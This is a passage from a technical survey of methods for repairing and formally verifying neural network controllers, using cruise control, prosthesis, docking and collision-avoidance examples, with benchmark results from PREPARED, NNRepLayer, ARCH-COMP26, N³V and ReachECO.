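The program adds these bounds and the bias to get an upper bound on the unit's input. The unit's output bound must be at least as large as that sum and at least zero. In later layers, the program changes only the biases, because the product of an unknown bound and an unknown weight is not linear. It minimizes the change to the network while requiring the bound on the command to be at most 15. Any solution therefore proves that the repaired network's command stays at or below 15 throughout the region.

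Like other interval bounds, the ones this method uses are loose. Controller B's upper bound is still 20 m/s, so the edit has to lower it by 5 m/s, although the controller actually exceeds the limit by only 1 m/s. If the size of an edit is the sum of the absolute changes to the parameters, the smallest edit that works for Controller B has size 1. Halving both input weights of h1 is one such edit, and lowering the unit's bias from 0 to −1 is another. At (0.5, 0.5), the first lowers the command from 11 to 8.5 m/s and the second lowers it to 6 m/s. The program rates the two edits equally because it measures only how much the parameters change, not how much the commands change.

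PREPARED produces proofs quickly and reliably. Tao and Thakur tested it on 423 cases from the 2022 verification competition in which a network violates a property, allowing ten minutes for each. It repaired all 423, most within 10 seconds and the slowest in 45. Of two older methods run in a loop with a verifier, fine-tuning with a DL2 penalty repaired 185 cases and APRNN repaired 117. In 66 harder cases, each method had an hour to make the network satisfy all its properties at once. PREPARED succeeded in 62, APRNN in 48 and DL2 in 45.

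The competition supplies no data for measuring accuracy, so these results don't show how well the repaired networks still perform their tasks. For example, a speed controller that always commanded 0 would count as a success.

Tao and Thakur measured accuracy on image classifiers. They took a network with 17.2 million parameters and 50 foggy images that it misclassified. The repair had to make the network classify each image correctly even after any small change to the pixels. SABR, in the table below, is a form of certified training.

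| Method | Images repaired with a proof | Accuracy on the ordinary test set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0 of 50 | 79.2% | – |
| PREPARED | 50 of 50 | 75.3% | 88 s |
| Fine-tuning with DL2 | 50 of 50 | 73.6% | 4,780 s |
| Fine-tuning with SABR | 50 of 50 | 57.1% | 38 s |
| APRNN | 5 of 50 | 79.0% | 20 s |

Repairing a network on 50 images with PREPARED lowered its accuracy by four percentage points, which is a considerable loss. A network with 51.9 million parameters lost only 0.7 points, but its accuracy was just 28.9% before the repair. The proofs cover a small box around each of the 50 images. They do not cover the 200 variants of those images with either more or less fog, of which the repaired networks classified 189 and 149 correctly.

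### Limits on how strongly the output reacts

Some rules concern the network's gradient, meaning how fast the command changes with each measurement. For example, an engineer might require the command to rise by no more than 8 m/s per unit of gap. Controller B breaks this rule wherever h2 is on, because its slope in x1 is a + b = 9 there.

Tao and Thakur's *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* introduces ProGrad, which applies APRNN's idea to gradients. ProGrad keeps every unit's on or off state fixed at each listed input, which makes the gradient linear in the weights of one layer, and then solves a linear program. In the example, an edit for the input (0.5, 0) could lower b from 4 to 3, which would fix the whole triangle because the slope is the same throughout. But a large network has far more pieces, and the next piece may have a different slope. ProGrad's guarantee covers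 only the listed inputs, and Tao and Thakur leave guarantees for whole regions to future work.

The ProGrad test closest to a control problem used a network with one input and 100 units in each hidden layer, trained on both the values and the slopes of a known curve. The trained network broke the slope limit on 4.3% of the samples. ProGrad removed all of these violations in ten seconds. Because the edit also minimised the output error, the average squared error fell from 0.00174 to 0.000015. On a large image classifier, ProGrad enforced its limits for 100 images in 22 minutes, and accuracy fell from 78.3% to 78.1%. With 1,000 images, it took almost four hours and accuracy fell to 77.4%. The limits in the image test concerned which parts of a picture influence the classification, so those results provide little evidence about vehicles.

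### A repaired prosthesis

Majd and colleagues tested repair on a physical device, a powered lower-leg prosthesis. Their network receives recent angles and angular velocities of the upper and lower leg and outputs an ankle angle. It has three hidden layers of 32 ReLUs and was trained on recordings of a healthy person walking.

NNRepLayer changes one layer of the network. It minimises the error on the training data plus the largest change to any weight, with the safety rule as a hard constraint at a chosen set of samples. Each ReLU needs a binary variable for whether it is on, so this is a mixed-integer quadratic program, which takes much longer to solve than a linear program.

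They repaired the network for three rules. The first capped the ankle angle, the second limited the change between successive commands, and the third, a conditional rule, kept the leg out of certain combinations of hip and ankle positions. Each repair used 150 samples, and the tests used another 2,000. The table gives the share of violations removed, the share of previously safe samples that the repair made unsafe, and the running time, averaged over 50 runs.

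| Method | Angle cap | Change between commands | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNRepLayer | 99% / 0.09% / 233 s | 98% / 0.19% / 112 s | 93% / 0.11% / 480 s |
| Retraining from scratch | 98% / 0.65% / 127 s | 98% / 0.28% / 101 s | 76% / 0.12% / 180 s |
| Fine-tuning | 97% / 0.95% / 25 s | 88% / 2.47% / 8 s | 72% / 0.27% / 18 s |
| REASSURE | 97% / 0% / 14 s | 19% / 85% / 30 s | no solution |

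NNRepLayer has a clear advantage only on the conditional rule. On the other two rules, retraining from scratch removed almost as many violations in less time. REASSURE did well on the plain cap, but on the smoothness rule it caused violations in 85% of the samples that had been safe.

Last-layer repair works for Controller B, but it had no solution for the smoothness or conditional rules. It can always enforce a cap, because the last layer can be set to output a safe constant. A constant can't satisfy the smoothness rule, though, because it can't stay close to a previous command that keeps changing.

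For the physical test, the same healthy person wore the prosthesis on an adapter and walked for ten minutes, which produced about 60,000 sensor readings at 100 a second. The commands stayed between −14 and 24 degrees and within the limit on their rate of change. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person.

The mathematical guarantee covers only the samples in the optimisation problem. Majd and colleagues acknowledge this and advise choosing samples that represent the inputs the device will receive. Clipping could have guaranteed both the angle cap and the smoothness rule for every input, but the study compares NNRepLayer only with other repair methods.

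*Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) adds a verifier to the repair loop. The verifier returns new counterexamples after each repair, and if the loop ends, the guarantee extends to a region. The paper reports the share of samples for which the angle cap held throughout a surrounding box. For boxes of radius 0.5, the share was 100% after one round. For boxes of radius 1, it was 88% after two rounds and 100% after three. The proof therefore covers neighbourhoods around known samples and may leave gaps between them. Size is another limit, since repairing a layer of 256 units took up to ten hours.

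### Keeping behaviour that was correct

Repairs that all meet the same cap can lead to different driving. For Controller B, the choices above give these commands in metres per second:

| Repair | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (1, 1) | Average over the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 11 | 10.5 | 16 | 11.67 |
| Smallest change to the last layer | 6 | 10.5 | 10.25 | 15 | 11.17 |
| Smallest error on the recorded drive | 6.2 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 15 | 11.30 |
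| Local patches | 6 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 15 | 11.33 |
| Clip, for comparison | 6 | 11 | 10.5 | 15 | 11.65 |

Minimising the change in the weights protects behaviour only indirectly. Majd and colleagues warn that small changes in weights can cause large changes in output, which is why NNRepLayer also minimises the training error. In the table, that approach reduces the sum of squared errors on the recorded drive from 0.31 to 0.20. But it protects behaviour only where there are recorded samples. If the recording contains no driving on a clear road, a repair could make the car needlessly slow there without increasing the training error.

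An engineer can also add a constraint to the optimisation problem to preserve existing behaviour, for example by allowing the command at (0.5, 0.5) to fall by no more than 0.1. For Controller B's last layer, this forces the command at (0, 0), where there is no gap ahead, up from 6 to at least 6.8, so the constraint moves the side effect to a more dangerous input. A better repair would edit an earlier layer or add a unit, which would let the function change shape in more ways.

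Repairing one property can also break another. In a test on a language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, Tao and Thakur started with 60 of 66 sentences proved robust. Fine-tuning with DL2 to repair the other six left only 52 proved. With PREPARED, all 66 were proved, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.5%. The verifier therefore has to check every old property again after any edit.

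### Repair as part of training

Several methods repair the network as a regular part of producing it, instead of only after it fails verification. SMLE, described in the previous section, corrects the output layer after every gradient step. DeepSaDe calls a solver during training to set the last layer's weights. Tao and Thakur report that DeepSaDe can take 500 times as long as training with a penalty.

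Yang and colleagues build repair into reinforcement learning, which has no recorded commands to correct. For the rocket lander, they compute the states in which the controller would act unsafely and start new training episodes from the corners of those regions. An unsafe action there receives a penalty, normally equal to the lowest reward seen so far. The controller keeps learning the task while it learns to avoid unsafe actions, and training stops only when the analysis finds no unsafe region and the average reward is high enough.

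Tao and Thakur use the term "provable training" for a simpler method, ordinary gradient descent followed by one PREPARED edit. They trained a network to imitate the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle, where mass must be conserved and nothing may flow across the boundary. The edit imposed both constraints on the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The boundary error on test data fell from 0.59 to about 0.0000002, while the overall prediction error rose from 0.26% to 0.50% and the total time rose from 395 to 684 seconds.

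Gradient steps taken after the last edit can undo it, so the final weights still need a proof. The timing of edits can also affect performance because, as with output layers, the network can adapt to edits made during training but not to a single edit at the end. However, a late edit is possible even when the controller's training data or training code is no longer available.

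## Verifying the vehicle's actual speed over time

A cap on commands does not by itself cap the car's actual speed. Suppose the controller now commands an acceleration a instead of a target speed and updates it ten times a second. A simple model of the car is

v' = v + 0.1(a + w),

where v is the present speed, v' is the speed a tenth of a second later, and w is the disturbance from slopes and wind, at most 0.3 m/s² in either direction. Suppose also that an output limit keeps a at or below 2 m/s². At 14.9 m/s, the permitted command of 2 can still take the car to 14.9 + 0.1 × 2.3 = 15.13 m/s. The controller has obeyed its limit, but the car has exceeded the speed cap.

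To keep v' at or below 15 under the worst disturbance, the command must satisfy v + 0.1(a + 0.3) ≤ 15, or

a ≤ (15 − v)/0.1 − 0.3.

This rule allows an acceleration of up to 0.7 m/s² at 14.9 m/s. At 15.0 m/s the limit is −0.3 m/s², so the car has to brake gently in case a slope or tailwind pushes it. Below 14.77 m/s, the rule allows more than 2 m/s², so only the original limit of 2 m/s² has any effect.

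If the car starts at 15 m/s or less and every command obeys the rule, its speed at the next update is also at most 15 m/s. The same argument applies to each later update, so the cap holds however long the car drives. The speeds up to 15 m/s are therefore an invariant, meaning a set of states that the system never leaves. The cap also holds between updates. While the command stays constant, the speed can rise no faster than a + 0.3, so its highest possible value comes at the start or the end of the interval.

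The argument holds only if the car can brake at 0.3 m/s² or more and starts within the cap. At 20 m/s, the rule would require braking at 50.3 m/s², which no road car can do.

Like a control barrier function, the rule turns a limit on the car's next state into an ordinary limit on the current command, which an output layer can enforce as min(z, 2, (15 − v)/0.1 − 0.3). Deriving such a rule is the hard part. This one took one line of algebra, but a rule about other traffic has to account for several seconds of motion. An engineer can either follow the car's motion under one particular network, or prove which commands are safe regardless of the network and then check that the network outputs only those.

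### Following every speed the car can reach

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states and computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach after one step, then after two, and so on. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes this procedure for a controller that updates at fixed intervals. Bound propagation first bounds the commands the network can issue from the current set. The method then holds the command constant until the next update and follows the vehicle's differential equations over that interval, using polynomials with an error margin. The resulting set is the starting point for the next interval.

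As an example, take Controller C, a network with one hidden unit:

a = 2 − ReLU(v − 12.5).

It commands 2 m/s² up to 12.5 m/s and less above that, reaching zero at 14.5 m/s. If the car starts between 13 and 14 m/s, the command is 14.5 − v, so the next speed is

v' = 0.9v + 1.45 + 0.1w,

which lies between 13.12 and 14.08. The upper end rises to 14.15 and 14.22 in the next two steps and approaches 14.8 without passing it.

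Repeating this step fifty times proves that the cap holds for five seconds. The proof extends to unlimited time if the analysis finds a set of speeds that the vehicle cannot leave in the next step. The range from 13 to 14.8 is such a set, because every speed in it leads to a speed between 13.12 and 14.8.

This calculation is exact because it substitutes the formula for the command into the formula for the car. A method that bounds the network first and the car afterwards has the dependency problem described earlier for interval bounds. It has to allow for a speed of 14 together with a command of 1.5, although Controller C gives that command only at 13. Its upper bound on the speed after one step is therefore 14.18 instead of the exact 14.08. The excess grows with each step, and after six steps the bound is 15.09, so the method cannot prove that the speed stays within the cap. Splitting the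 starting range into ten parts and following each one separately only delays this failure until the eleventh step.

Early closed-loop methods often had this problem, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026). In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write that tools that pass sets forward step by step lose too much precision, while tools that encode the car and the network as one optimisation problem are too slow for large networks. Their method, CLIPPER, combines all the time steps into one calculation and computes linear bounds on it, so the bounds retain the link between speed and command. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem. Li and colleagues also put the vehicle model and the network into one calculation, which for Controller C would give the exact 14.08.

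Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools but still call scalability the central obstacle. The number of state variables is a large part of the problem. If an analysis divides each variable's range into ten parts, two variables give 100 regions and twelve give a trillion. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward analysis with backward analysis, which works out which earlier states lead to a given set of later states, to try to reduce the computation.

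### What the tools could verify in 2026

An annual friendly competition is a good guide to what reachability tools can do. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents results for four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware.

| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | All four tools verified it |
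| Cart with a rotating weight, three controllers | 4 | 5 or 20 s | Three tools verified all the controllers, immrax two of them |
| Simple steered car | 4 | 10 s | Three tools verified it |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Three tools verified it |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | Two tools verified one controller; three found a violation by the other |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
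| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | Three tools verified it |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the previous advice | 10 s | Verified for some initial climb rates, violated for others |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | CORA and CROWN-Reach verified it |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, two controllers | 4 | 6 s | All four tools verified one controller, two also verified the other |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool verified it from the full starting set |
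| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Only CORA verified it, from a smaller starting set |

The tools verified the cruise control benchmark in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. The car ahead starts 79 to 100 m away and begins to brake, and the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. The closed-loop guarantee is narrow, because each car's starting speed varies by only 0.2 m/s and the proof covers only five seconds. The car ahead is still travelling at about 23 m/s at the end of that period, so the proof doesn't cover what happens if it brakes to a standstill.

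CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges were a hundredth as wide.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the verification failures in the docking task to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. The simulated flights looked safe, but the set of reachable states that CORA computed kept growing. JuliaReach could prove the limit held after the range of starting velocities was halved. For the pole on a cart, they suspect the high update rate is the cause. The controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds takes 500 rounds of network and physics calculations, and each round can loosen the bounds a little.

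Each network has at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became faster and cut one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

A proof also depends on when the controller is assumed to issue commands. Three tools verified the single pendulum assuming a new command every 0.05 seconds. Immrax models the network as reacting continuously, and under that assumption the same controller violates its requirement.

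Two controllers were trained for the obstacle-avoiding robot, one with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with a method that updates the weights using whole sets of inputs. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach took 135 and 22 seconds, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller. Both controllers met the requirement, so set-based training made the proof easier without making this robot safer. The comparison covers only one controller of each kind.

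### Proving once which commands are safe

Every reachability proof in the competition covers a fixed period, but a cruise controller has to be safe on trips of any length. Proving that requires an invariant like v ≤ 15.

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a formal language for proving such invariants in systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. A dL proof usually concerns a control envelope, a rule that states which commands are allowed in each state, and so covers every controller that obeys the rule. For the speed cap, the statement to prove is roughly

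v ≤ 15 → [(choose any a ≤ (15 − v)/0.1 − 0.3; drive for up to 0.1 s)*] v ≤ 15.

The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star means any number of repetitions. The proof uses the argument above to show that v ≤ 15 remains true after one round of choosing and driving.

KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover for dL, so a person guides the proof and the program checks it. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), which concerns a controller in self-driving software, describes KeYmaera X's automatic routines for real arithmetic and differential equations as particularly useful.

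*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) connects the proven envelope to a network with a method called VerSAILLE. An existing technique, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the new command. A verifier then looks for a state inside the invariant where the network's command violates the formula. If a sound verifier proves that no such state exists, the envelope's guarantee for unlimited time also applies to the network.

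For Controller C, the verifier would have to show that a(v) ≤ (15 − v)/0.1 − 0.3 for every v up to 15. At 14.9 m/s, the controller commands −0.4 and the limit is 0.7. At 15 m/s, it commands −0.5 and the limit is −0.3. The command would exceed the limit only above about 15.02 m/s, which is outside the invariant. Controller C therefore keeps the car within the cap from any starting speed up to 15 m/s, and the verifier can show this without tracking the car from step to step.

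The drawback is that somebody has to find and prove the envelope first. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, notes that VerSAILLE starts from an existing dL proof, whereas its own method builds the invariant from the equations for the drug in the body.

Envelopes for vehicles also tend to contain curves, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues wrote a tool, N³V, to handle the curves. It encloses each curve between straight-line pieces and sends the resulting linear problems to an ordinary verifier. It then checks every suspected violation against the original curve. This exact check involves only the network's few inputs, not all its neurons, because a ReLU network is linear within each suspected region.

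### Cruise control for a trip of any length

Teuber and colleagues tried the method on a car that follows another car moving at constant speed. The state consists of the gap p and the relative speed v, which is negative when the gap is closing. If B is the strongest braking available, the invariant is

p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v²,

so the following car can still avoid a collision by braking fully. This is the stopping-distance formula behind the gap-dependent cap, applied to relative speed. The envelope adds the distance the car covers before its next decision. For example, suppose B is 5 m/s², the gap closes at 10 m/s, and the controller decides every 0.1 seconds. Coasting then uses up 1 m of the gap before the car can react. It is allowed at a gap of 12 m, because 2 × 5 × 11 = 110 is more than 10² = 100. At 10.5 m it isn't allowed, because 2 × 5 × 9.5 is only 95.

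The study used two networks trained by reinforcement learning, one with two layers of 64 ReLUs and one with four. It set the braking deceleration B to 100 and considered relative speeds from −200 to 200. In metres and seconds, B would be about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the experiment tests the verification method but provides little evidence about real road cars.

Each analysis took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and on how finely N³V approximated the curves. About 3% of the larger network's inputs led to unsafe commands, some of which caused crashes in simulation. Two rounds of retraining, which started more runs in the unsafe regions, removed nearly all of the unsafe commands. The rest occurred at gaps below 0.08 and relative speeds from −2 to 0.1, a region that makes up less than 0.001% of the range studied. Outside that region, N³V proved the retrained network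 safe for a trip of any length. Teuber and colleagues suggest that an emergency-braking backup could cover that region.

Of four reachability tools run on 0.009% of the same state space, only NNV could prove anything. It took 711 seconds to prove that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds, whereas N³V took 124 seconds to prove safety over the whole space for unlimited time. The difference is so large partly because the envelope already accounts for the car's motion, so N³V only has to analyse the network. The competition results show that reachability tools can verify a cruise controller for several seconds when the starting set is small, so they don't fail on cruise control in general.

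The largest networks in the study, with 270 ReLUs each, advise pilots on how to avoid a collision. Against an intruder in level flight, N³V proved two of the eight networks safe, excluding the advice "clear of conflict". It found between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions in each of the other six, and listing them took up to five and a half hours per network. In one case, the network changed the previous advice from a climb to a descent, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. The study also includes an airship controller that performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space. Unlikely gusts of wind could make it fail, which the team discovered only through verification.

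### A highway where the car ahead can brake

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, allow the front car to brake as hard as it can at any moment, which is a less generous assumption than constant speed. They assume only a guaranteed minimum of braking power for the following car. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower at 5 m/s², they stop in 25 m and 40 m respectively. The follower therefore needs a gap of at least 15 m, plus an allowance for the length of a car and the time until its next decision. Prebet and colleagues proved an envelope of this kind in KeYmaera X for any values of these constants.

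The networks they checked choose between braking, holding speed and accelerating. In the networks supplied with the case study, the "brake" action did not match the written specification. It lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating towards 15 m/s. The team therefore trained a new network in the same simulator, with actions that set the acceleration directly.

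N³V found 14,917 counterexample regions in this network in 3.6 hours. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's usual traffic and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. The network also crashed in 996 of 1,000 test runs with a braking front car. Cars in the usual traffic rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

For the next network, the team changed training so that 80% of runs started in states where the car could still brake in time, and other cars had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop at each decision. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons and assumed that full braking power was always available. The new network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs in which the car in front braked. By the earlier calculation for tests without a violation, its crash rate under those test conditions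 is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

Verification still returned 11,059 counterexample regions after 1.9 hours, even though testing found no crashes. Simulations based on those regions produced 4,852 crashes in usual traffic and 8,713 with a braking front car. The drop from 14,917 regions to 11,059 does not measure improvement, because the regions differ in size and the later check covered up to five cars instead of two. The fall from 996 crashes to none in testing is better evidence that the new scenarios helped, although the easier braking assumption may account for some of it. Retraining on harder starting states also helped in the cruise control study, where it removed most failures and the verifier located the rest.

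In 181 simulated cases in usual traffic and 40 with a braking front car, the following car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which the dL proof rules out. Prebet and colleagues traced this to the simulator, which moves cars in short time steps. For example, if a simulator keeps a car at its old speed during each step, a car braking from 10 m/s at 5 m/s² takes 10.5 m to stop with steps of 0.1 seconds and 10.05 m with steps of 0.01 seconds, when it should take 10 m. With finer steps, the crashes under emergency braking disappeared, but almost all of those caused by the network remained.

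Neither highway network passed verification, but the same dL formula can serve as a run-time filter. With this filter, the first network had no crashes in 1,000 runs in which the front car braked. The filter relies on the same vehicle model as the proof, but the simulator sometimes let cars exceed the model's assumed top speed.

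## Repairing failures that begin several steps earlier

A filter built from a control envelope relies on knowing in advance which states the car can recover from. Without that knowledge, an engineer who sees a simulated crash may correct the last command before it, when it was already too late to prevent the crash. A car doing 15 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 22.5 m to stop. If an obstacle stands 10 m ahead, the car will hit it whatever the controller commands. The controller should have braked earlier, while the car still had room to stop.

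The losing set contains every state from which no controller can avoid a violation. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle d metres away, it contains every speed above √(10d), so the gap-dependent speed cap keeps the car out of it. Most systems have no such formula. Kresse and colleagues note that computing the losing set exactly can be intractable, and that no algorithm can do it for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. Their repair method, ReachECO, learns parts of the losing set during repair.

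### Working back from the failure

Suppose a car's controller issues the command "hold speed" every second, and a repair may replace "hold speed" with full braking at 5 m/s². The car starts at 15 m/s, 40 m from an obstacle, and a gap of zero counts as a collision.

ReachECO first runs a forward reachability analysis. The gap shrinks from 40 m to 25 m and then to 10 m, and the next command leads to a collision. The method marks the state at 10 m as failing and looks for another command there. Braking for one second still uses up 12.5 m, which is more than the remaining gap, so neither command prevents the collision.

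The search therefore moves back one step, to 25 m, and must find two safe steps in a row. Braking there leaves the car at 12.5 m and 10 m/s. Over the following second, the car avoids a collision whether it brakes or holds its speed. ReachECO records the constraint that the car must brake at 25 m and may then either brake or hold its speed.

The search gives priority to commands close to the original ones, so the new controller brakes at 25 m and holds its speed at 12.5 m. The forward analysis resumes and fails again at 2.5 m, where the car is still moving at 10 m/s. Another search goes back to 12.5 m and finds that the car must brake there and again at 5 m. The repaired controller stops the car 2.5 m from the obstacle. The car stays there, so the analysis has found an invariant and the proof holds for unlimited time.

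The first failure also revealed that both commands at 10 m and 15 m/s end in a collision, so that state belongs to the losing set. Once ReachECO adds it, the analysis rejects any command that leads to that state, one step before the collision would have shown up.

Here each set of states is a single point. ReachECO instead follows boxes, meaning ranges of gap and speed, and also checks everything the car passes through between two commands. With boxes, constraints from different failures can conflict. For example, one failure may require steering left in a part of the state space where another requires steering right. ReachECO gives all the constraints to a solver, which looks for one controller that satisfies them all. If there is none, the method goes further back for some of the failures. It returns "unknown" only if it reaches the starting states and either finds no safe continuation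 or finds that the constraints there contradict each other.

### A controller made of cells

ReachECO needs a controller that divides the state space into finitely many boxes, called policy cells, and issues one fixed command in each. An ordinary ReLU network doesn't do this, because its command varies continuously with the measurements.

Kresse and colleagues use differentiable weightless controllers, which engineers can train by gradient descent and then convert exactly into a digital circuit. The circuit compares each measurement with a list of thresholds, which define the cells. It then passes the results through small lookup tables and counts the 1s in the output to select a command.

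Because every state in a cell gets the same command, the forward analysis doesn't have to bound the network's output, and a repair can change one cell without changing the others. The patch is a small circuit that detects when the state is in a repaired cell and adds a stored correction to the command. It runs alongside the original circuit and adds no delay.

### What the theorems guarantee

By the soundness theorem, if ReachECO returns a controller, no run from the starting set enters the unsafe set within the stated number of steps. If the analysis reached a set that the system doesn't leave, no run ever enters the unsafe set. The theorem assumes that the computed boxes contain every state the system can reach, and that the method recomputes every step that a repair affects. Kresse and colleagues disclose that they used generative AI tools to help write the proofs and to derive the first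 versions of the bounds on motion between commands, and say they reviewed this work.

The termination theorem guarantees that the procedure ends if there are finitely many cells, commands and time steps, and if the solver always finds a joint solution when one exists. The procedure ends because each new constraint rules out the controller that caused the failure, and a fixed grid with a fixed list of commands allows only finitely many controllers. Retraining a ReLU network on counterexamples has no such general guarantee.

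The completeness result guarantees that ReachECO returns a certified controller if it tries every possible command at every step and some controller on the same grid passes the analysis from every starting box, using the method's final losing set. Kresse and colleagues call such an exhaustive search "largely aspirational", but a corollary shows that the search only has to include the commands that the safe controller would use. An answer of "unknown" therefore doesn't prove that the controller can't be repaired, because the search may have tried too few commands or the boxes may have been too large.

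### Cruise control

The main test uses the cruise control model from Teuber and colleagues' study, including its unrealistically strong brakes. Kresse and colleagues trained five circuit controllers, which crashed the car in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. The starting set covered about 96% of the states in which the car is less than 100 m behind the one ahead and closing, but can still avoid a collision.

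ReachECO certified all five controllers for unlimited time. This took about 2 seconds with the exact losing set and about 19 seconds with only the unsafe set. With the exact losing set, the mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, and none of the 1,000 simulated runs per controller ended in a crash. Each collision reduced the reward by 2,000, so most of the gain probably came from removing collisions.

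The 19-second result depends on a helpful hint. In those runs, the search tried only full braking, which is the right emergency response in this model. With 11 possible commands, the search was infeasible at this range, because some repairs had to look 11 or more steps ahead. A smaller starting set, with gaps up to 30 m, shows how much knowledge of the losing set helps:

| What the search had to work with | Average time |
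|---|---|
| 11 commands, no learning of the losing set | 163 s |
| 11 commands, losing set learned during repair | 29 s |
| 11 commands, part of the losing set computed beforehand | 11 s |
| Full braking only, losing set learned during repair | 5 s |
| 11 commands, exact losing set | 3 s |

Kresse and colleagues also compared ReachECO with other repair methods at the full range. Commands run from −1 to 1, where 1 is full braking. The times include verification only for the methods that obtained a certificate.

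| Method | Controller | Losing set supplied | Certified | Time | States with a changed command | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Circuit | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| ReachECO, braking only | Circuit | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, checked by reachability analysis | Circuit | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, checked by N³V | ReLU | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
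| REASSURE patches | ReLU | Yes | Verifier couldn't handle the patched network | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| More reinforcement learning | ReLU | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The fairest comparison for ReachECO is supervised fine-tuning on the same circuit controllers. Fine-tuning trained each controller to brake fully in the failing states and to keep its old commands in 100,000 safe ones. Every fine-tuned controller was certified, but fine-tuning changed the commands almost everywhere, and the average change was nine times as large as ReachECO's.

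The ReLU rows are harder to compare because the ReLU network needed less correction. It crashed in 12.7% of runs before repair, while the circuit controllers averaged 24.6%. Its lower crash rate may partly explain why REASSURE changed so little. Fine-tuning with N³V changed far more states than ReachECO did, but its average change was the same size.

The last row shows the ReLU network after 200,000 more training steps, in five separate runs, with a reward based on the smallest gap so far. None of the five controllers reached 100% measured safety, and in some runs the ordinary reward fell substantially. The safety tests were harder than typical driving because they started close to the losing set, where a small error can cause a crash. Even so, the results show that this kind of training didn't remove the failures that verification would find.

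### No crashes in testing, but no certificate

In a second task, Car2D, a simulated car must pass two obstacles, with a new steering and acceleration command every second. The original controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, which by the earlier calculation gives 95% confidence that it fails in less than 0.3% of runs from the same starting set. But the reachability analysis could not certify it, because the set of states it computed touched the unsafe set at the third step.

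ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing the steering in 39 of its 40,000 cells. Most failures needed only one safe step, but seven searches extended three steps ahead.

The original result has two possible explanations, and Kresse and colleagues don't rule out either. The controller may have failed in rare situations that the 1,000 runs missed, which is plausible because the simulated runs almost never entered some of the repaired cells. Or the boxes may have included states that the car can't reach, in which case the repair corrected a failure that could never happen. Simulating the old controller from inside the failing boxes would help only partly, because a crash from such a state matters only if the car can reach that state from the starting set.

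For an engineer who needs a certificate, having to change 39 cells is a small drawback under either explanation. But the repair is not evidence that the original controller was dangerous.

### Docking a spacecraft

No competition tool could verify the docking task from the full starting set. Kresse and colleagues certified three circuit controllers from a larger starting region and followed them until they docked, which took more than 850 steps. The whole process took between 15 minutes and just over an hour per controller.

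One of the three controllers needed no repair. Much of this success therefore comes from using controllers that are easy to analyse. The second needed changes to 5 cells. The third was safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs from the starting region and needed changes to 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. Even so, its patch is almost as large as the original circuit, because the hardware has to recognise each changed cell. The competition's controller, a different network, remains unverified.

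### When a new obstacle appears

A certified controller can also become unsafe because its surroundings change. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) repair both the controller and its safety proof when a new obstacle appears.

Their proofs use a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that is at most zero on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones. At every safe state, it must also satisfy

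B(next state) ≤ λ·B(present state), with λ between 0 and 1.

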